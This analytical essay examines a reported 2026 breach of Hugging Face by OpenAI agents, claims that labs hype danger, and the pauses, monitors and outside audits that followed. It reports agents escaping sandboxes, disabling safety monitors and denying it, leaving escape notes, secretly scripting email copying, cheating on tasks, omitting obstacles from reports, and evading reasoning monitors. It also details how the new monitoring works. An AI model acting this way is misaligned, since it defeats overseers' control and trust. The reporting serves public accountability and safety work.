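The Mint columnist cites Facebook as a precedent. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The columnist argues that the scandal advertised Facebook's power to influence people, so the company's $5 billion fine could count as an investment. But Facebook's revenue growth slowed from 47 per cent in 2017 to 37 per cent in 2018.

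Some of Serazio's own research suggests otherwise. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, with AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. Companies apparently prefer to look helpful in their advertising. But commercials are aimed at consumers, and fear might still persuade investors.

Talking about AI's dangers can also hurt labs. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, told Straight Arrow that the industry's talk of danger and lost jobs has caused the backlash against AI and the protests against data centres.

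It is also unclear how impressive the breach was. Alderson points out that package services like the one the agents escaped through often let users reach arbitrary websites by design. He thinks the escape is less evidence of an AI breakthrough than of a tool being less secure than people had thought. Hugging Face also runs models and code that strangers upload, which gives an attacker many ways in. Bode's *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired* quotes a security analysis that found the agents took inefficient routes, repeated completed actions and produced reams of incoherent commands. An investor who read all this might learn little more than that the models were numerous and persistent.

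The claim that danger attracts investment is plausible but unproven. OpenAI postponed its share offering after the breach and raised money at a lower valuation than it had sought. Other causes may explain both, but neither is evidence that investors paid more because the models seemed dangerous.

### Rules that large firms can afford

A regulation can help a company that has to obey it. Suppose a safety rule cost every AI developer $50 million a year. OpenAI would spend 0.1 per cent of its annualised revenue on the rule, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend half of its revenue. An established firm may support an expensive rule if it hurts competitors more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs.

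Hussain and the New York Post suspect that labs raise the alarm to gain an advantage over competitors. Once the leading labs define safety, Hussain argues, the cost of compliance rises fastest for their rivals, open-source projects and foreign firms. Blast's *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?* likewise says that vague talk of existential risk lets the giants write the rules and makes people forget the energy AI consumes and the jobs it threatens. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slowing the development of advanced AI, which Stratechery's *Hugging Face* dismisses as unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI". This suspicion differs from the others because political control could restrain Anthropic too.

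Large labs do get an early say in rules. In August the White House sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft of its framework for testing advanced models, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. But whether a rule favours them depends on what it requires. California's reporting law covers only developers of models above a very high computing threshold, so it does not apply to most start-ups.

A rule could favour some large labs without costing small ones much money. For example, in the week of OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would, according to Straight Arrow, require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. A lab that runs its model on its own servers can do this easily, but a developer that publishes its model's weights can't, because anyone may already have a copy. A strict version of the rule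 would therefore protect OpenAI and Anthropic from open competitors, whether or not its sponsors intended that.

The breach is a poor argument for such a rule, because the attacking models belonged to a lab that keeps its best models closed. Hugging Face also had to investigate with an open model, GLM 5.2, because the safety filters on the leading labs' models blocked its requests. Alderson asks why anyone campaigning against open models would have included that detail.

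Sam Altman's visit to Congress in August also doesn't fit well with the idea that labs use incidents to push for legislation. When reporters asked whether Hugging Face had come up, he answered "not really" and said he was there to preview a new model. He may have been avoiding the question, but if he hoped to turn the breach into legislation, the visit was an obvious opportunity to raise it.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* rejects the theory that labs invented the danger for profit, mainly because the warnings began before there were profits to protect. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Altman called for government regulation of superhuman AI in February 2015, ten months before he founded OpenAI. Researchers with no stake in the labs are also worried. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics,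 more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

The article also retells a New Yorker story about Page Hedley, who was a policy adviser at OpenAI in 2017 and proposed a coalition of labs to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, didn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money. If safety had been a sales strategy from the start, Brockman should have been easier to persuade.

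This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, and even some critics of the labs agree. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* accuses the industry of cultivating a myth of dangerous genius but says the industry now seems to believe it. Newport's *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* blames the labs' ideological commitment to superintelligence.

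But lab leaders who sincerely believe in strict AI rules may still be pleased when those rules hurt a competitor. We also can't infer from a leader's genuine fear of extinction how his communications staff will describe a break-in. Motives alone can't settle who is right, since opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Jensen Huang, who dismisses the "doomsday narratives" as theatrics, runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if AI companies slowed down.

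### Moving the blame to the model

OpenAI said that its models were "hyper-focused" on solving the test and went to extreme lengths. Klingebiel thinks this statement invited readers to conclude that perhaps nobody at the company had done anything wrong. He paraphrases it as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". OpenAI's description is accurate, but it directs attention to the models rather than to the people who ran them without adequate monitoring. Straight Arrow found that national media mostly repeated the company's framing, which Klingebiel attributes to journalists working on deadline.

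The August report makes deliberate blame-shifting harder to believe, because OpenAI described in it early warnings that its staff had received and weaknesses in how they escalated them. Blame-shifting would also be a poor legal strategy, since California bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. It might work better on the public, but none of the critics offers evidence that readers of stories about rogue AI blame the company less.

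Some critics overcorrect. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, says that the agents were not "cheating" or "hacking" but following a logical path that OpenAI had failed to block. This description leaves out that the agents' instructions forbade what they did. Oli Buckley, a Loughborough University professor whom Bode quotes, says more carefully that the models had no agenda of their own and pursued an objective that someone had given them, which fits the evidence.

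The company can be at fault even if the model misbehaved. Similarly, an owner who leaves the gate open is responsible if their dog bites a neighbour, though the dog may know it isn't allowed to.

### What the facts count against

| Fact | Staging | Exaggeration | Profit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim disclosed first | Strongly against | Somewhat against | No bearing |
| Outside investigators confirmed the events | Strongly against | Against invented facts, but not against alarming words | No bearing |
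| Labs disclosed other cases late | Against | Somewhat against | Does not exclude it |
| Disclosure brought lawsuits | Against | Somewhat against | Makes it smaller |

To stage the breach, OpenAI would have needed Hugging Face, the victim, either to join the plot or to announce the attack on its own. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* offers a simpler explanation, that OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose its part because Hugging Face had gone public.

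Hugging Face also used strong language before anyone had mentioned OpenAI. Its July announcement said that an autonomous AI system had driven the attack "end to end" and that the attack was unlike anything the company had handled before. So OpenAI didn't invent the idea of an autonomous attacker. The Hindustan Times article argues that hardly anyone cared until OpenAI spoke, which is some evidence that OpenAI's statement drew the attention. But a famous company admitting that its own models carried out an attack is a bigger story than an attack from an unknown source, so the attention doesn't show that the statement was exaggerated.

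The outside investigation made the breach look worse, as Platformer's title *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* suggests. If OpenAI had wanted to exaggerate the danger in July, it could have emphasized the hundreds of cooperating agents, although it may not have known about them yet. It did overstate what its models had done when it said they had taken material from Hugging Face's production database.

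Some of the most colourful language came from people outside the lab. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* notes that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel blamed the attack on "three consecutive secret AI civilizations". Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, says this brought Patel enormous visibility, but also that OpenAI had encouraged people to think of the agents as human.

Labs would probably publicize more of their incidents if they expected to profit from every one. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI had made public no more than a third of its losses of control.

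One of the most dramatic details also came from unnamed people rather than OpenAI. They told Reuters, in a passage Platformer reproduces, that an agent had left notes, apparently meant for future versions of itself, explaining how to escape the company's internal constraints. Companies sometimes leak on purpose, but OpenAI could have published this detail itself if it had wanted to sound frightening.

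None of this excludes profit afterwards. A lab can try to hide an incident, fail, and then make the best of the story.

The lawsuits count against staging for another reason. If OpenAI had arranged the attack, its staff would have acted knowingly, and hacking laws, which are hard to apply to an accident, would have clearly covered what they did. A lab that staged an attack would risk prison for its employees to get publicity that a successful product launch could bring. The lawsuits are weaker evidence against exaggeration, because OpenAI may not have expected them when it chose its words in July.

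These facts make it very unlikely that the incident was staged. The charge of exaggeration is plausible mainly as a complaint about tone. OpenAI may have profited from describing the incident, but nobody has measured the profit, and the legal costs may already exceed it.

### California's third position

The California Attorney General says in his complaint that OpenAI's "self-serving statements" evoked fantasies of rogue machines, and that the attack was actually the foreseeable result of poor precautions.

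This sounds like Khlaaf's criticism, but Khlaaf denies that the models have autonomy or intent. California, by contrast, alleges in its complaint that they behave unpredictably, can take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions", and could threaten almost anything connected to the internet. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. California needs the danger to be real because it argues that OpenAI knew about the danger and went ahead anyway.

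California's claim that OpenAI made misleading promises about safe testing is nearly the opposite of the marketing argument, which holds that labs gain by presenting their models as dangerous. A company can boast that a model is dangerous and also insist that it is safely contained. The two messages support each other, since customers who buy a powerful model want to hear that it is under control.

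California has not yet proved its case, but its explanation requires only ordinary haste, not a machine with its own plans or a conspiracy at OpenAI.

### Whether silence would be worse

OpenAI said in July that it was publishing its preliminary findings to help defenders understand the attack and judge what models can now do. This is the labs' best answer to the argument that they publicize incidents as marketing. If a lab knows that its agents can break out through a package service, other companies that rely on such services need to know too. Critics would also have been much angrier if OpenAI had kept quiet and someone else had traced the attack to it.

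Individual employees make a similar case about larger dangers. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Astral Codex Ten, he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving. That makes his warning hard to explain as an attempt to raise the company's value.

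The reply justifies disclosing an incident, but not every way of describing it. Defenders need to know which flaw the agents used, when they used it and what traces they left. Calling the incident "unprecedented" doesn't help them fix anything. A warning about attacks also leaves out the use of AI for defense. Thickstun expects computer systems to become more secure if attackers and defenders have comparable models, because AI is cheaper than a human security expert.

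The bigger problem is that labs haven't followed their own principle that silence about danger is worse than alarm. OpenAI allegedly never made some incidents public.

### What would tell the versions apart

The most useful test would be whether labs publicise incidents that make them look careless without making their models look capable. The abandoned wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in May is a good example, because writing on an abandoned site takes little skill. *«Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αρχίζει να ξεφεύγει από τον ανθρώπινο έλεγχο»*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of a New York Times article, says the agents had started out collecting simple demographic and economic data. OpenAI did not disclose the episode until outsiders had found it.

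That fits the theory that labs advertise impressive failures and hide embarrassing ones. It fits equally well with the theory that labs disclose an incident only when a victim has already called the police. To separate these explanations, someone would have to sort OpenAI's 80 or so incidents by how much skill the agents showed and by whether outsiders already knew about them. As an invented example, suppose outsiders knew of none, and 40 were impressive and 40 were dull. Disclosing 25 of the impressive incidents and two of the dull ones would look like advertising, while disclosing 14 and 13 would mean that skill had almost nothing to do with the choice.

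Internal documents could settle more of these questions. A plan for the breach written before July would prove that OpenAI staged it, though there is no reason to expect one. Drafts in which communications staff replaced plain wording with alarming wording would support the charge of exaggeration. A presentation that used the breach to impress investors would show that OpenAI tried to profit from it, but not that the attempt succeeded. California can demand such documents if its case survives OpenAI's first objections.

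The regulatory argument should be tested differently, by checking whether a lab supports rules that would cost it more than its competitors. Compulsory audits of internal tests and large fines for concealing incidents would fall mainly on the biggest developers. A lab that wanted protection from rivals would resist such rules and favour licences for everyone or limits on publishing model weights.

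Plaintiffs now quote labs' warnings against them, and how labs respond may also show why they publish those warnings. If labs say less, we will learn little, because lawyers would advise honest and cynical labs alike to do so. But the argument that labs describe incidents as marketing will be much harder to believe if a lab keeps describing its failures in detail, including the dull ones, while each description adds to its legal bills.

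## What labs changed after incidents

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI twice halted training of its most capable models and cancelled one that it had planned to sell, while Anthropic suspended some tests and part of its training. If incidents make labs more careful, the effect should show in these decisions, because stopping work costs a lab much more than talking about an incident. It is harder to tell why the labs acted, because either fear of lawsuits or a bad conscience would have led them to stop.

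### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's response after it learned of the breach. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and reviewed each job before letting it restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experiments after that.

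Product work and smaller training runs continued during the pause. Some of the slowdown was due to Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, because the model might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September.

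Only part of the cost is public. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the attack. At its September rate of revenue, the company takes in $15 million in less than three hours. Greg Brockman said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The delay to training may have cost more than the investigation, but that depends on whether OpenAI used the idle processors for other work.

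The new monitoring works in stages. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text it produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use. As a hypothetical example, if computing for those models cost $2 billion a year, monitoring would add $400 million. The added computing is better evidence of a lasting change than a two-week pause, although OpenAI could later reduce the monitoring.

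OpenAI also changed how staff should respond to alerts. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the on-call teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, responders let the ExploitGym run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it unless they could establish that the alert was a false alarm.

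### The second pause

OpenAI had to use its new procedures less than five weeks after announcing them. On 20 September an agent in training was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. OpenAI had meant to keep it off the live internet, but the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, there was confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff ended it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, which was about five times the limit if the 30-minute rule applied.

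OpenAI then halted all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It also abandoned the model involved, even though the model's training already penalised this behaviour. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since strengthening its test systems in August.

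Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Some escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, with no internet access for models in training. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* uses the company's count of 11 days, which starts on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run. OpenAI decided on the wider halt later and announced it on 25 September, so much of the work may have stopped for only about a week.

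Outsiders have not confirmed all the repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

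OpenAI has since built what it calls a Control Room, which can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This will help if a run continues after the order, but the longest delay in September came before anyone gave one.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that within a week of the restart, two agents doing coding work inside OpenAI had disabled or removed safety monitoring, and one of them denied it. On 18 November, the company disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran the scripts.

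### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September OpenAI also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters says it had planned to release in October. The company said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new top model.

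It is not clear that the wait produced a safer model. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of OpenAI's complaints about the cancelled model. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with the older GPT-6, so it may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1.

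Cancelling GPT-6.1 is still the clearest case of a lab giving up revenue over a model's behaviour. GPT-6.1 was almost ready, while the pauses delayed models that OpenAI might sell later. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, so it had a reason not to wait longer if it wanted to look competitive that week.

### Anthropic

When OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. It then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), says both had resumed, so the outside tests stopped for less than six weeks. Anthropic also suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. Most of these tasks had restarted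 by the end of August, while others were waiting for a manual review or a better monitor.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had claimed that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's own training pause had probably begun by then, since it lasted several weeks and was largely over by 31 August. The LessWrong post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* judges that this pause was smaller than OpenAI's, but neither company has published enough for a firm comparison.

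In early April, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. News reports often list this move among the company's responses to the July disclosures, which came later. Gizmodo notes that around the time the move began, Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns. Product teams stopped developing most new features, some researchers left training work for a while, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. The reassignment was probably the most expensive measure Anthropic took, and it began before anyone outside the company had complained about a break-in.

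The same spring, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use. Some were impossible to complete, and others rewarded cheating. Researchers later tested the effect of such tasks by training a model on 80 real ones that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack outside companies. The same model before that training, and several that Anthropic sells, did not misbehave to the same degree.

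The experiment suggests that repairing training tasks can prevent some escapes that a better sandbox would not. But the break-ins happened between April and July, during and after these repairs. Anthropic says its security effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. It also admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

Outside testers must now check that a sandbox is sealed before each evaluation, run monitors that can end a test, and confirm that the tasks can be solved. The last rule would have caught one of the problems with ExploitGym, where perhaps a third of the tasks were unsolvable. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), Anthropic said in November that it had delayed a stage of pre-training, the first phase of building a model, to improve safety, and had temporarily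 stopped some tests that gave models internet access.

### Google and Meta

Much less is public about Google and Meta. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry had no need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September, but limited computing power, as well as safety, can lead a lab to restrict access. Neither decision can be tied to the break-ins by the companies' models. According to Axios, all the leading labs joined in a letter about "pacing the frontier", but that phrase doesn't commit any of them to stopping.

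### What the order of events can show

If fear of the law drove these changes, one might expect them to follow lawsuits. Most came earlier.

| Change | Duration | Known cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reassigns engineers | From April; mostly finished by early summer | Most new product features | Before any disclosure |
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Delay; up to $15 million of computing for the investigation | After Hugging Face contacted law enforcement, before any lawsuit over the breach |
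| Anthropic suspends tests and some training | Several weeks | Not published | After OpenAI's disclosure, before the FTC's subpoenas |
| OpenAI's second pause | Up to 11 days | Delay and an abandoned model | After 15 states had demanded transparency, days before LASST sued |
| OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra | Successor released on 17 November | Lost sales, amount unknown | Same week as Florida's motion and LASST's lawsuit |

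The timing of OpenAI's changes is the best available evidence about what caused them, but it is weak. A lab can fear a lawsuit before one is filed. OpenAI's lawyers could have predicted in July that a state would sue, and prompt repairs make it harder for a plaintiff to obtain an injunction. Political pressure also began early. Two members of Congress introduced a bill on shutting down dangerous models in the same week that OpenAI admitted its role. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the second pause came only hours after OpenAI disclosed incidents involving federal websites. But OpenAI had also just had a new escape, so either the disclosure or the escape could explain the timing.

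Fear of federal regulation explains a lab's decision to announce a halt less well than fear of the states does. Condon quotes President Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so a lab that wanted to please him had little reason to announce a halt. It might still have hoped to prevent Congress or a later president from imposing one.

Anthropic's spring measures are easier to explain by conviction than its summer ones. In February it had also discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to cheat, when no outsider knew about the cheating. But these measures also protected Anthropic's business.

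Employees also had some influence. Many at Anthropic signed a letter calling for coordination on pacing, and in November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for limiting the most powerful systems until people can control them reliably. Exame relays an Axios report in which more than two dozen people familiar with the labs' discussions said that some unreleased models had become harder to control. One option under discussion was to stop training more advanced models, but neither company has decided to do that.

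A simpler explanation for OpenAI's first pause is that its agents had taken over part of its research systems, and it could not sensibly continue training there until it had removed them. OpenAI would have had this reason to pause even without regulators, worried employees or moral concerns. This explains the first days of the pause better than the later weeks, when OpenAI was building monitors that also protect outsiders.

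The only change with a clear cause is Anthropic's search of its records, which Anthropic says it began because of OpenAI's disclosure. No court or agency had ordered either company to look. The search found three break-ins that Anthropic had missed for months, which is a strong practical argument for labs to share accounts of their failures quickly.

### Promises to outsiders

On 12 September Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026), the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

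OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will review the company's alignment tests for six weeks, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

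The outside assessors have less access than OpenAI's employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. If someone OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

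These limits matter because the most damaging facts about the July breach concerned what staff had noticed and advised. An assessor who could read staff messages might have learned in June that agents were using the package service as a message board. Selected models and test results alone probably wouldn't have revealed this.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators investigating the breach, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop. Korbak may have a grievance, because he was one of three safety employees OpenAI fired that autumn, but his job gave him direct knowledge of how the company treats evaluators.

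Commentators disagree about whether pressure produced even this much. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, and mentions California's lawsuit just before the announcement. The lawsuit and OpenAI's announcement both came on 16 November. But Transluce dated its own announcement, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, 13 November, so OpenAI cannot have arranged the programme in response to the filing, though it may have known that a lawsuit was coming. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thinks nobody was forcing the company to do anything.

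Almost nobody outside the labs can enforce these promises. The assessors have agreements with OpenAI, but their terms are narrower. Apollo's best protection is its right to explain publicly what it could not examine and how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may remove confidential information, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. These terms make it harder to present a restricted assessment as a full one, but they don't require OpenAI to give Apollo more access.

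A regulator could argue that a broken promise deceived the public, as California already argues about OpenAI's earlier statements on safe testing. Altman's pledge is more specific than those statements, but customers are no more likely to have relied on it. The accord is even weaker, because the president, who is best placed to complain about a breach, opposes slowing down.

Labs can also withdraw a commitment before it becomes burdensome. Anthropic had promised for years to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable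 safeguards.

Anthropic still paused some of its training five months after dropping its pledge in February, so a lab may do voluntarily what it no longer promises. But the summer pauses lasted only weeks. Dropping the pledge matters most when a pause would be long enough to let rivals get ahead, and no lab has yet accepted a pause like that. OpenAI said its safety policy required its slowdown over Astra, which shows that a written rule can have some effect. The company could have rewritten the policy, but that would have drawn attention to the change at a very bad time.

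### Two product failures in 2025

Labs have withdrawn faulty models before. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. Users mocked it, and on 28 April the company began restoring the previous version. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but people in trials seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it. The company promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches.

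In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the chatbot's instructions, and promised to review such edits and monitor Grok around the clock. Those measures did not prevent Grok from praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks on X that July. xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped Grok's written replies and apologised four days later. It blamed a change that had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extreme posts by users.

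Grok's failure did not keep customers away for long. xAI launched a new model the day after the posts, and within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million.

Both companies acted within days, without waiting for a court, because millions of people could see the problem and it was easy to fix. OpenAI could go back to a working older model. An agent that breaks out of a test may leave no sign that customers would notice, and the lab can't undo the damage by restoring an earlier version. We therefore can't infer much from the speed of the 2025 responses about how fast a lab will act when the victim is a third party. The GPT-4o case also shows that a lab can override its testers when its metrics look good. OpenAI's responders similarly overrode an alert a year later.

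### What it means when incidents recur

After July, OpenAI kept announcing incidents, including six in a single day in September, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Kahn notes that until the 20 September escape, everything OpenAI had disclosed dated from before it discovered the Hugging Face attack. The company was finding these old incidents by searching its records, so they don't show whether the August measures worked.

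Counts of new incidents can mislead too. The number on record depends on how many tests a lab runs, how often agents escape and how many escapes the lab notices. With invented figures:

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Chance of an escape per run | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Actual escapes | 10 | 10 |
| Share the lab notices | 30 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Incidents on record | 3 | 9 |

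Although this lab has made each run four times safer, its record looks three times worse. Outsiders would still be no safer than in spring, because the same number of agents escape. More capable models complicate the comparison further because they are better at finding flaws, so a lab may have to improve its defences just to keep the chance of an escape the same.

A falling count could also mean that later models hide their misbehaviour better, a possibility METR raised when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

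Comparing how a lab handled similar failures is more useful. In July OpenAI took 11 days from the agents' reaching the internet to the alert that led it to investigate, and by then they had broken into another company. In September an alert reached a person in time to stop a single agent that had only sent some questions to a chatbot. The tasks were different, and an agent looking for a blogger is less likely to attack anyone than one practising exploits. Even so, OpenAI's detection seems to have become much better. (Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend. If OpenAI confirms this, the comparison will look worse.)

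Prevention improved less. The agent still got out, and the agents that OpenAI later used to attack its systems found more ways out. No lab has solved the problem of people who see a warning and carry on. OpenAI's responders carried on after a warning in June, and its staff hesitated for hours in September. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer.
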